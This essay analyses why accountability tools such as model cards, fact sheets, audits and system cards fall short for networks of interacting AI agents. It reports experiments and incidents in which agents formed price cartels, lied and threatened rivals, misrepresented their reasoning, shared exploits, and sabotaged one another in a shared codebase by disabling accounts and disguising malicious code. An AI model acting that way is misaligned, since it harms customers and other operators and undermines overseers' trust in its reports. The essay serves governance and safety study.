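# Why accountability methods built for single models fail for networks of interacting AI agents

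## Accountability and the tools built for single models

A person or organisation is accountable when it must explain its conduct to someone who can judge that conduct and impose consequences. Several tools meant to support accountability in artificial intelligence (AI) date from 2018 to 2020. They include model cards, which are short documents about a trained model; fact sheets, in which a supplier describes an AI service; and audits that a company carries out before it releases a product. Each covers a single model, service or product. Companies have since begun to build networks of AI agents, which are AI models with tools and memory that take actions towards a goal. In these networks, one agent's output becomes another's input. Some researchers argue that the older tools cannot support accountability in such networks, because interactions between agents can cause harm even when every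 agent works as its documents describe.

### What accountability requires

The definition above follows Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens was writing about the European Union when "accountability" had become a loose word for good government. He wanted a definition narrow enough that a researcher could check whether a given official or agency was accountable at all. In his definition, an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a minister, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Someone other than the forum can impose these consequences. For instance, an ombudsman often exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act on it.

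Under this definition, an organisation does not become accountable just by publishing information, because there may be no particular person or body that examines it. An accountable actor explains what it has already done, but accountability can still prevent harm because people who expect to be questioned later tend to behave differently.

Software cannot fill the role of the actor. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) points out that algorithms are neither moral nor legal agents, but the organisations that design and deploy them can answer for what they do. In a network of agents, the actors are the suppliers, who build models or agents, and the operators, who put them to work. When several pieces of software produce a harm together, it is hard to trace that harm back to the organisations that should explain it.

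Bovens describes an older version of this difficulty, the "problem of many hands". Many people work on a policy before it takes effect, and an outsider struggles to tell who contributed what. He lists four options for whom a forum can hold to account: the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each person in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considers the last option the most morally adequate, and it also requires the most information. The other three assume that everyone involved belongs to one organisation, which is not true of agents from different firms.

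### Agents, networks and an insurer

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it work in a loop: plan a step towards the goal, act with the available tools, observe the result and repeat. This definition comes from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), prepared by the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses a stricter definition. It counts a system as an agent only if it can work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into smaller ones, change things in the world and not merely converse, and adapt to new tasks.

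A network consists of two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. They may do this through messages, structured requests from one program to another, or a folder of files that several agents read and edit. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents, because each has its own context. Unlike agents that only work side by side, agents in a network can behave differently depending on what the others do, so nobody can fully predict the network's behaviour from the design of any one agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts the resulting failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, all of which require more than one agent.

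In a hypothetical example, an insurer pays for car repairs, and repair firms submit claims through their own agents. The insurer uses three checking agents, bought from three different suppliers. Each examines the claim and votes to approve or reject it, and a fourth agent pays if at least two approve. No person looks at ordinary claims. The repair firms' agents can see which claims the insurer pays, so the votes can affect how they write later claims.

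Parts of this already exist. In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched a system in Australia that handles claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoiled in a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven agents divide the work: one plans it, one watches over data security, and the others check the customer's cover, confirm the weather, look for fraud, calculate the payout and write up the case. A human then decides whether to pay, a step the invented insurer has dropped. Payment without a human decision is also plausible, although the known case involves simpler automation than a network of agents. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the company processed 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims fully automatically in 2025.

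The example also contains two kinds of link. The insurer controls the links among its own four agents and can change them. The repair firms' agents belong to other companies, so for those links the insurer can rely only on its contracts and terms of business. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources report treats this difference as the central variable in governing such systems. It also adds a harder case, in which the operator may have no agreement with an agent on the open web.

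### Model cards, fact sheets and audits before release

Before model cards, developers had no standard way to document a trained model, and systematic errors came to light only after the model was in use and people it harmed had complained. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. To address this, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers release every model with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, its limits and its test results for different groups of people. A buyer could then judge whether the model suited the job before using it. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues also hoped that people affected by a model's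 decisions could use the card to pursue remedies, which brings it close to accountability in Bovens's sense. Their two worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments, each a model with one narrow task.

The fact sheet is for a different reader, the software developer who never handles the model. Many developers send data to a service over the internet and get an answer back without seeing what happens in between. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a paper from IBM Research, proposes that suppliers of such services declare each service's purpose, performance, safety and security. The idea comes from the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which companies in telecommunications, transport and other industries state that a product meets a standard. The supplier runs the tests itself, and the paper proposes that the declaration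 be voluntary at first.

Arnold and colleagues deliberately chose the service as the unit. A service that translates speech from one language into speech in another may contain separate models for recognition, translation and synthesis, and a customer could not learn how the combination performs from documents about each model. "Systems composed of safe components may be unsafe", they wrote, adding that a safe system can sometimes be built out of unsafe components. So the worry about networks is in part as old as the tools. The fact sheet assumes a single supplier who can test the whole service and sign for it. The invented insurer could perhaps sign for its own four agents, but not for those of the repair firms.

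Later proposals widened the unit further. A system card describes a whole AI product, including its safeguards. In *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA quotes Meta as saying it introduced system cards because models may interact differently depending on the system around them, so a model card gives an incomplete picture. Winecoff and Bogen's *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation schemes and found several that cover both entire systems and their components. Practice is well behind the proposals. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only four had a system card about the agent itself, and 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact had no public information. Because much of the documentation is missing even for single agents, any test of what these documents can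 do has to distinguish missing documentation from flaws in the tools themselves.

An audit goes further than a document because somebody other than the developer asks questions. Auditors from outside a company usually arrive after release, and they often can do no more than feed a model inputs and study its outputs. Raji and colleagues proposed an internal audit before launch, by employees with access to the training data, the intermediate versions of the model and the people who built it. It has five stages:

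- In scoping, the auditors review what the product is for and who might suffer from it.
- In mapping, they record who built which part, and begin a systematic list of the ways the design could fail.
- In artifact collection, they gather the existing documents, model cards among them, and use these to decide what most needs testing.
- Testing then examines the product against those risks.
- Reflection weighs the results before the company decides whether to launch.

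One illustration is an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The model card lists the risk that someone will read a smile as proof of good feeling. The training data's documentation shows that nearly 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under, which gives the auditors a reason to test the booth on older customers. The company can abandon the product if the risks outweigh the benefits, so the audit can have consequences that a model card lacks.

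But the method depends on access. The insurer's auditors could inspect its payment agent thoroughly, the three suppliers' models only as far as the contracts allow, and the repair firms' agents hardly at all. Even inside one company, Raji and colleagues write, problems that emerge once a system is in use can be difficult or impossible to trace to their source, and decisions that were each correct in their own context can cause trouble when combined.

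### The claim under test

In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (multi-agent systems), Saad Alqithami (2025) writes that model cards and fact sheets "target monolithic models" and fail to address three problems in multi-agent systems. The first is diffuse responsibility, where many agents or people contribute to an outcome and none seems answerable for it. The second is drift, where behaviour changes after testing ends. The third is the accumulation of local harms, where effects too small to matter at any one agent become serious across the network.

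This argument takes up two sentences in a review of earlier work, before the paper turns to its main subject, a framework for monitoring a network as it runs. It has little support. For diffuse responsibility, Alqithami cites a survey of methods by which several agents jointly solve an optimisation problem, and for drift, a survey of AI ethics guidelines. The point about local harms has no citation. The description of the tools is also not quite right, because the IBM group designed fact sheets for services that may contain many models.

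The claim may still be true, but it combines several statements that could be true or false separately and need different kinds of evidence. The argument has five premises.

1. *The documents describe the wrong unit.* A model card covers a model, a fact sheet a service and a system card a product. The insurer may hold accurate documents for all three checking agents and have nothing on how their votes combine, or on how the repair firms' agents react to them.

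2. *Safety of the parts does not carry over to the whole.* Suppose each checking agent wrongly approves 5% of inflated claims, and its documents give that figure correctly. If the three make their mistakes independently, at least two of them will approve the same inflated claim about 0.7% of the time. If they share a blind spot and always err together, the insurer pays 5% of inflated claims, roughly seven times as many. The documents would be identical in both cases. Three suppliers are no guarantee of independence, given that nearly all the agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues rely on just three families of models.

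3. *Responsibility does not divide cleanly.* When all three checking agents approve a false claim, each supplier can reply that the insurer would have paid anyway on the other two votes. The repair firm's agent wrote the claim, and the insurer chose the voting rule. It is unclear what share of the blame each of them should carry, or whether shares are the right way to think about it.

4. *One agent's part is hard to find.* Even with an agreed rule for dividing responsibility, someone has to establish the facts. A payment record shows that two agents approved. It need not show whether one of them misread an invoice or whether the repair firm's agent had misdescribed the damage several steps earlier.

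5. *Audits expire.* An audit reports how a network behaved on a certain date. Afterwards a supplier may update its model, or the repair firms' agents may settle on the wording that gets claims paid, and in the latter case the network has changed although the insurer has altered nothing.

The case against documentation rests on the premise that safe parts do not always make a safe whole. If they did, the insurer could collect good documents from everyone, and it would matter little that each document describes a single part. The inventors of fact sheets conceded in 2018 that safety does not always carry over, and the Gradient Institute repeats the point for agents built on language models in *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*. The premise that audits expire matters because the insurer could otherwise audit the entire network instead.

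The premises about dividing responsibility and finding one agent's part apply after the harm has happened, when a forum wants an explanation. Here the argument looks weaker inside one firm than across several. If the network rejects a customer's valid claim, the customer does not need to know which checking agent erred. The insurer chose the agents and the voting rule, so the customer can hold it to account as an organisation, which is the first of the strategies Bovens describes. The insurer is in a worse position when it wants to know which supplier to confront, and so is a regulator who suspects that the repair firms' agents have learned to inflate claims at several insurers at once.

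## What a model card leaves out when agents interact

We can check whether these documents describe the wrong unit by filling one in. Suppose the supplier of one of the insurer's three checking agents writes a complete and honest model card, using the nine sections Mitchell and colleagues proposed. The middle column of the table below contains invented entries for that agent, and the last column lists what the insurer would still not know about its network.

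| Section | Entry for one checking agent | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Supplier, version, release date, type of model, contact address | Whether the other two checking agents run on the same underlying model |
| Intended use | Judging car-repair claims from photographs and invoices; not for injury claims | Whether a person reads the vote, or two votes trigger a payment |
| Factors | Age of the car, quality of the photographs, language of the invoice | Which agent wrote the claim, and which earlier decisions it has seen |
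| Metrics | Share of inflated claims approved, share of honest claims rejected | How often the three agents make the same mistake |
| Evaluation data | 10,000 past claims with known outcomes | How claims change once repair firms' agents react to the votes |
| Training data | Past claims by region and type of car | How far the other agents learned from the same claims |
| Quantitative analyses | 5% of inflated claims approved, with separate figures for older cars and poor photographs | The error rate of the vote as a whole |
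| Ethical considerations | Honest customers may lose money through wrong rejections | Who answers to a customer when the vote goes wrong |
| Caveats and recommendations | Test again when new car models appear | How the agent behaves next to agents from other suppliers |

None of the nine sections covers the order in which agents act. The card would be the same whether the three checking agents voted at the same moment or two of them read the third one's reasons first. The sections also leave out permissions and shared resources. If all three agents can write in the claim's folder, a mistaken note from one ("garage confirmed the damage") becomes evidence for the others. The format's first examples, a smile detector and a comment filter, only return a score, so there was little reason to record their permissions.

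Still, a model card could cover more than the table suggests. Mitchell and colleagues meant developers to adapt the sections, and the factors section already covers the environment in which a model works. They meant conditions such as lighting and humidity, but a supplier could count other agents as part of that environment. The sample card for the comment filter also rules out fully automated moderation, which is a condition on the system around the model. The checking agent's card could likewise rule out payment without a human decision.

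The paper even contains an argument for testing combinations. It cites a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected her claim because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men, so Black women got neither job. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should report results for each group and for combinations of groups. The same reasoning applies to agents, since good results for each one can hide a bad result for the combination. Testing combinations is difficult for the supplier mainly because it does not know which other agents the insurer will buy.

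### A fact sheet for the same agent

The fact sheet gets closer to the network, because Arnold and colleagues ask how customers use the service. Several of their questions have revealing answers for the checking agent:

- *Who provides the input?* The repair firms' agents do, through the insurer's claims portal.
- *Does the output go straight into another tool, or does a person check it first?* It goes straight to the payment agent.
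- *How could someone attack or abuse the service?* A repair firm could submit slightly different versions of a claim until one gets through.
- *Are the patterns in new data largely static?* No, because the repair firms learn which claims succeed.

These questions cover only whatever directly sends the agent input or receives its output. They leave out the other two voters, which do neither. The supplier also writes one fact sheet for all its customers, many of whom may use the agent on its own, with a person checking its work.

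Suppliers may also decline to answer. "Proprietary" is a valid response to the questions about purpose, and in the sample fact sheet for an invented fingerprint service, it is the supplier's whole answer when asked how it monitors the service for drift. Arnold and colleagues say a supplier might reasonably keep its algorithm secret when it detects fraud in health insurance claims, for example, but they think it should at least name the class of algorithm and explain some sample outputs. Those details may not be enough for the car insurer, which needs to know whether its three checking agents miss the same problems.

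For services with parts from several organisations, the proposal is that each organisation writes a fact sheet for its own part, and the one that assembles the service combines the sheets and adds "any necessary additional information". Arnold and colleagues expect market pressure to make this work, much as shops pass their customers' demands on to manufacturers. The insurer could probably put such pressure on its three suppliers. But the fact sheet has no specific questions about the voting rule, the permissions or the joint error rate, which would all fall under "additional information". A repair firm also has no obvious reason to contribute a sheet, because it is not one of the insurer's suppliers.

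### How organisations use the documents

The argument so far has assumed that the supplier is willing and thorough. Winecoff and Bogen found evidence about implementation in only eight of the 37 documentation schemes they reviewed, and added 14 studies of how documentation works in practice. The studies describe staff with too little time or incentive to write documents, poor communication between teams, obstacles for employees who want to act on an ethical concern, and paperwork that does not fit into daily work. These problems all concern companies documenting their own systems, and would presumably get worse if the missing information belonged to another firm.

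Winecoff and Bogen suggest that an organisation documenting a whole system could include a diagram of how the parts interact. A diagram of the insurer's own four agents would supply much of what the model card omits.

It is less clear whether outsiders could do anything with such documentation. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) interviewed 19 people who work on AI policy, 13 in civil society and six in law or regulation. Each reviewed a completed example of a document such as a model card or system card. The participants valued the documents, but worried that companies would showcase their most admirable models and not the risky ones, that everyone would rely too much on transparency to bring about change, and that companies would use the documents to shift the duty of responsible use to end users. They also thought the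 documents treated end users' interests as secondary.

These opinions come from a small, mostly American group and do not show that the documents have had such effects. But the worry about passing on duties applies well to networks. A supplier could add the line "test this agent together with your other agents before use" and so give the insurer a job it can only partly do.

### System cards and their tests with several agents

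A defender of documentation could reply that system cards have already solved the problem of covering only one model, since they can describe a product made up of a team of agents. Recent system cards are also far more thorough than model cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages, and part of it covers tests with several agents.

In these tests, Anthropic had copies of Opus 5 work together on one task in two arrangements. In the first, five or ten agents all saw the full task and messaged each other while a designated lead coordinated them. In the second, a lead agent created helpers that saw only the instructions it gave them. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information on the web, the team of ten answered 93.6% of questions correctly, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. Anthropic estimates that the team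 worked 5.9 times as fast as a single agent. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, a team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time one agent needed. The teams used more computation, so they cost more.

These results would help a customer decide whether a team of agents is worth its price. They cover accuracy, speed and cost, but not how the agents treated one another or whether one agent's error spread to the rest. Anthropic ran the tests on a pre-release version without the filters that screen for misuse, and advises readers to use the scores only to compare arrangements of agents. The insurer's network also differs from the teams tested because its agents come from several suppliers and some of them work for firms with opposing interests.

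Few other cards go further. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson wrote in August 2026 that Vending-Bench Arena was the only test with several agents in any system card, apart from the basic capability tests in the Opus 5 card. That slightly understates the number of capability tests, since Anthropic had already reported a BrowseComp score of 86.57% for teams in its card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This omission does not affect Anderson's main complaint that current tests fail to measure what agents tend to do in groups.

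Vending-Bench Arena comes closer to doing so. It is a variant of an Andon Labs test in which one agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, managing stock, prices and suppliers (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In the Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location, which leads to price wars, according to Futurism. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a round in which Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate their prices. All of them were paying $1.50 for a drink, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

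The Arena resembles the insurer's dealings with the repair firms much more than a team of identical agents does, but its headline score is money. A stable cartel could raise every member's balance, so the score does not separate good management from price-fixing, and somebody has to read the emails. Anderson reports that emails from earlier rounds showed Claude models lying, forming illegal cartels, threatening rivals and refusing to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8.

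Tests with several agents can therefore reveal bad conduct that a supplier can correct, which is a good reason to include them in system cards. The correction may not last, since Opus 5, a later model, was among those that coordinated prices. No supplier will test the insurer's particular network, so the insurer would have to run the tests itself to write a system card for its four agents.

### The Agent Card of the A2A protocol

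Agents from different firms already exchange a document about themselves, though for a different purpose. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google released in April 2025, lets one agent find another and give it a task. More than 150 organisations supported it by August 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). Under the protocol, an agent publishes an Agent Card, a short machine-readable file that other agents can usually find at a standard web address.

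According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, an Agent Card must contain the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where others can reach it, the formats it accepts and returns, the optional protocol features it supports, and its skills. Each skill has a name, description and keywords, and may include example requests. The card can also include security requirements, digital signatures, a link to further documentation and the name of the organisation that provides the agent.

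A repair firm's agent might list the skill "prepare repair claims" on its card, with the keywords "cars" and "invoices" and the example "Submit a claim for a replaced bumper". No standard field would show the insurer how many of the agent's past claims turned out to be inflated, because the card exists to match tasks with agents. Other agents read the listed skills to decide where to send work, so the owner has an incentive to make them attractive. Google Cloud defines skills as behaviours that the agent is "likely to succeed at", and Ghumare calls the example requests "closer to product copy than to documentation". A signature can show that nobody has altered the card since the owner signed it, but not that the description is accurate. The provider's name is optional, even though it matters most for accountability because it identifies the organisation that would have to explain the agent's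 conduct.

The protocol also lets agents cooperate without having to share their internal thoughts, plans or tools. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls this "opaque execution" and has agents rely on the capabilities they declare and the information they exchange. This makes it easier to connect agents that different companies have built with different software, but it leaves out facts the insurer would want. The company Storyteq, for example, warns developers not to expect fields for tools, permissions or model choice in its agents' cards. The insurer could not learn from such a card whether the agent that writes a claim runs on the same model as the agents that judge it.

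Opacity does not fully explain why information about conduct is missing. A repair firm could publish the share of its claims that insurers later corrected without revealing how its agent works. The protocol allows this, because an agent can declare extensions to the standard and even require its partners to comply with them. An association of insurers could define an extension for claims history, though it would still need a way to check the figures.

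### Disclosing the tested pattern of interaction

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) want regulators to require documentation of the pattern in which agents interact. In their simulated credit decisions, the same agents approved different numbers of applicants when they spoke in a different order. They propose that providers of high-stakes systems disclose the agents' roles, the order in which they act, how their outputs are combined, and how much the results varied when the pattern changed. Auditors would then test other plausible patterns as well as those the vendor chose.

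Writing the description itself takes little work. For the insurer, it would fit on a page: three agents vote separately, none sees the others' votes, two approvals trigger a payment, and no person looks at ordinary claims. Anthropic needed about as much space to explain its two team arrangements, including which agents saw the task and which tools each one had.

The tests require the most work. Four agents that act one after another can be ordered in 24 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million, even before testers vary the voting rule or the permissions. Testers would have to choose a sample, and a vendor could choose one that makes its system look good. The evidence for the proposal is also narrow. Bajaj and colleagues used artificial loan applications and four models of modest size, and every agent within a run used the same model, so their results do not cover a system that mixes suppliers,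 like the insurer's.

A supplier cannot test a network it has never seen, but it can state which arrangements of agents it has tested. If the checking agent's documents recorded that the supplier had tested it only alone and alongside two copies of itself, the insurer would learn that its own mixture of agents was untested. Such a statement seems worth requiring even if the broader proposal proves too costly. The insurer, as operator, could then test the mixture and report the joint error rate, which no supplier can measure alone. It should probably report to a regulator rather than the public, because a dishonest repair firm could learn from a published voting rule that it needs to fool only two of the three agents.

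The repair firms' agents are harder to describe in a model card. They join and leave without the insurer's approval, and they change their claims in response to its decisions, so the insurer has no fixed pattern to disclose. It could document what information it lets those agents access, and how its error rate changed in trials where test agents kept rewriting rejected claims.

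## Why tested agents can form an unsafe network

Suppose 50 agents share one computer system, and each may use up to 3% of the system's capacity. In tests, each agent uses 2.5% and so passes. When all 50 work at once, they demand 50 × 2.5% = 125% of the capacity, and the system stalls, although no agent has exceeded its limit. A limit of 2% would be safe for 50 agents but not for 60, so whether a limit is safe depends on how many agents share the system.

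Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar failure among agents that managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon started background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Frequent requests make sense for an agent that has the system to itself, but they block everyone when all the agents make them.

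Results like these are emergent outcomes, meaning that they come from interaction between agents and that nobody designed or instructed any agent to produce them. A faulty part, by contrast, also fails when tested alone, and repairing it solves the problem. Emergent outcomes also differ from deliberate collusion, in which the agents agree on a joint plan.

Real cases often combine a fault in one agent with faults in how agents interact. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources report describes one from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to find it, created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it was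 not real. The invention was a fault in one agent, but most of the wasted time came from how the others treated the file.

Anthropic's pricing game shows both collusion and something close to an emergent outcome. Three to eight agents, all with the same costs, sold goods. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it gives no price levels, and sellers in fierce competition also end up charging the same price.

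### A theorem with three capabilities

The capacity example involves adding up quantities, but danger can also come from combining abilities, as Spera (2026) proves formally in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. Suppose one of the insurer's agents can read customers' bank details but cannot contact anyone outside the company, and another can email anyone but cannot see bank details. Neither agent can leak the details alone, but together they can if they are able to pass information to each other.

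The formal version starts with a set of capabilities and a list of rules. A rule {a, b} → {c} means that whoever has both a and b can also obtain c. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains A and everything that can be obtained by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden one, f, and the single rule {u₁, u₂} → {f}. One agent holds only u₁ and the other holds only u₂. The rule requires both, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, and each agent is safe on its own. Together they are unsafe, because cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, which includes the forbidden capability.

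An auditor who draws the dependencies as a graph of pairwise links will miss this. An arrow from u₁ to f means that u₁ alone is enough to obtain f, so it would wrongly mark the first agent as dangerous by itself. An arrow from u₂ would do the same to the second agent. With neither arrow, the pair looks safe. Every path in the graph starts from a single capability, so the graph can't show two agents reaching something together that neither could reach alone. Spera acknowledges that the auditor could add an artificial point meaning "has both u₁ and u₂", but the auditor would first have to know that this combination matters.

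Spera made the counterexample minimal on purpose, which leaves it open to the objection that it is somewhat contrived. He considers its small size a strength, because no improvement to either agent removes the problem. He also concedes that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied for decades how people gain access by combining permissions. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that safe parts always make a safe whole, but we can't infer from it how often safe parts make an unsafe one.

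The theorem also assumes that agents in a group pool all their capabilities. If the insurer blocks every direct and indirect channel between its two agents, the dangerous combination never forms. Pooling does happen in practice, however. According to Anderson, agents in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 used exploits that other agents had shared.

Spera offers some evidence that combinations matter in ordinary work. Of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public collections, 42.6% included a step that needed several earlier results at once. But most such steps are presumably harmless, such as a flight booking that requires both a price and a visa check.

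*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how often combinations do harm, although it studies parts of one agent rather than several agents. The agent could update its own memory, instructions, skills and tools. In one illustration, an update to the instructions adds Bob to a group with access to bank accounts, and an update to the memory adds an account. Each update is harmless alone, but together they let Bob use the account.

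To find such cases, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with neither update, with each one separately and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was unsafe with both updates and safe in the other three versions. On one set of banking tasks, 22 of 157 suitable pairs failed (14%). On a much broader set, 19 of 1,243 failed (1.5%). A third set had only 11 pairs, of which two failed. The researchers also found 18 failures that needed three updates. The agent was safe with any one or two of those updates, so testing every pair would have missed these failures.

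An auditor with a complete list of rules could check a network quickly by pooling the agents' capabilities, computing the closure and looking for anything forbidden. By Spera's definition, recognising a minimal dangerous combination takes one closure computation for the combination and one more with each capability removed in turn. Spera states that this problem is computationally hard (coNP-complete), which appears to be a mistake. Listing every dangerous combination can take very long, because there may be exponentially many. The larger practical problem is that nobody has a complete list of rules for agents that can find new uses for their tools.

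### The order of speaking

In an experiment on credit decisions, Bajaj and colleagues kept the agents fixed and changed only how they interacted. The 5,760 loan applications covered every combination of 12 names, five credit scores, four residence statuses, three incomes, four ages and two loan sizes. Four agents acted as compliance officer, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. In one arrangement they worked in a chain, where each read everything the earlier agents had written and the last one decided. In the other, they assessed the application separately and a judge, also a language model, decided.

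In the chain, a small model with 3 billion parameters approved from 67% to more than 95% of applications, depending on the order of the roles. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the approval rate varied by 14 percentage points. Elsewhere the paper gives these ranges as 59 and more than 21 points, so the size of the effect is unclear, but either pair of figures would matter a great deal to a lender.

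Bajaj and colleagues attribute much of this to cascades, in which later agents follow earlier ones instead of the evidence. Small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while large models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost none. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since four copies of a capable model might agree on most applications without reading each other's opinions. The effect of speaking order is better evidence of influence. Although the last agent made the decision, approvals were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. An early agent's wording also affected decisions. When it called a risk "slightly elevated but acceptable", risk managers later in the chain took this as a warning, and denials rose by 23% compared with a neutral description of the same data.

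Separate assessments removed the effect of order but led the small model to approve about 98% of all applicants, including 95% of those with low credit scores. Approval rates for different groups were almost equal, so the system would pass a common test of fairness, but it was useless for judging risk. Bajaj and colleagues call this functional collapse. The 70-billion-parameter model did not collapse. It approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high ones.

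That result fits badly with the paper's title, which says that safety and fairness depend on the pattern of interaction and "Not on Model Scale or Alignment". A larger model solved the problem in this case, and the experiment did not vary alignment. There is good support for the more modest conclusion that the pattern of interaction matters as well as the model, so testing one agent alone is not enough.

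Anthropic found a similar gap between individuals and groups in a test where no agent had all the facts. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two investments. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, but the groups often failed to share the decisive facts or to give them enough weight.

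### High prices without an agreement

In both of those experiments, the agents were supposed to cooperate. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) showed that competing agents can also produce a bad outcome. The researchers first tested several language models as the only seller in a market and chose GPT-4 because it set prices best. They then had two GPT-4 agents compete.

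Each run lasted 300 periods. In every period, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could leave notes for themselves but not message each other. Their instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the rival was a computer program.

Under the paper's demand formula, competition should have lowered prices. Each unit costs 1 to make. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92 for each product and earn about 34 per firm in every period. But a firm that cuts its price to 1.60 while the other stays at 1.92 earns about 41, so both have a reason to cut. If each considers only the current period, they end up at about 1.47, where each earns about 22 and neither can gain by changing its own price.

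Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the agents' instructions, with 21 runs each. One emphasised that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47, but the version about profitability led to much higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and to profits close to the maximum. A merchant who wrote that harmless-sounding sentence would have no reason to expect it to make customers pay more.

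To find out why, the team reset runs to an early period and inserted a plan into the agents' notes, such as avoiding drastic price cuts that could start a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices. In the price records, agents also tended to answer a rival's cut with cuts of their own for several periods, which makes cutting less attractive to the rival. This caution is good for each agent's own firm, but customers pay more when all the agents act this way.

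Even if an agent's reluctance to cut prices is a fault, a test with one seller would not reveal it, because a high price is the correct answer there. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and got similar results. The results also held when demand varied randomly, when one product was better and when the two agents had different instructions.

Some differences between agents make collusion weaker. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of equally patient agents kept prices high, but introducing differences between them weakened this collusion. A difference in model size alone did not weaken it, because the larger model could set a high price and the smaller one could follow.

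Regulators cannot rely on agents' written reasoning to reveal collusive pricing, because honest reasoning does not guarantee competitive prices. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers and compared their written reasoning with their behaviour. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intentions accurately but misrepresented how it arrived at its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched how it set prices still kept them above the competitive level.

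All these markets are simulations with few sellers, and real customers do not follow a formula. Still, the repair firms' agents are in a similar position. By watching which claims get paid, each agent might learn, without contacting another firm, that it has little to gain from charging less.

### Three agents in one codebase

Anthropic's experiment with a shared codebase produced much more obvious misconduct. Three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite the Python server software on a shared machine in a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

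All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking the others out or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the rest and then relented.

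Writing malware is bad behaviour in any setting, so these agents were not really safe individually. But a test of one agent with one instruction would have given it no rival to attack. Whoever gave the three instructions created the conflict, although each instruction was reasonable alone. Three managers in a company could easily create the same kind of conflict.

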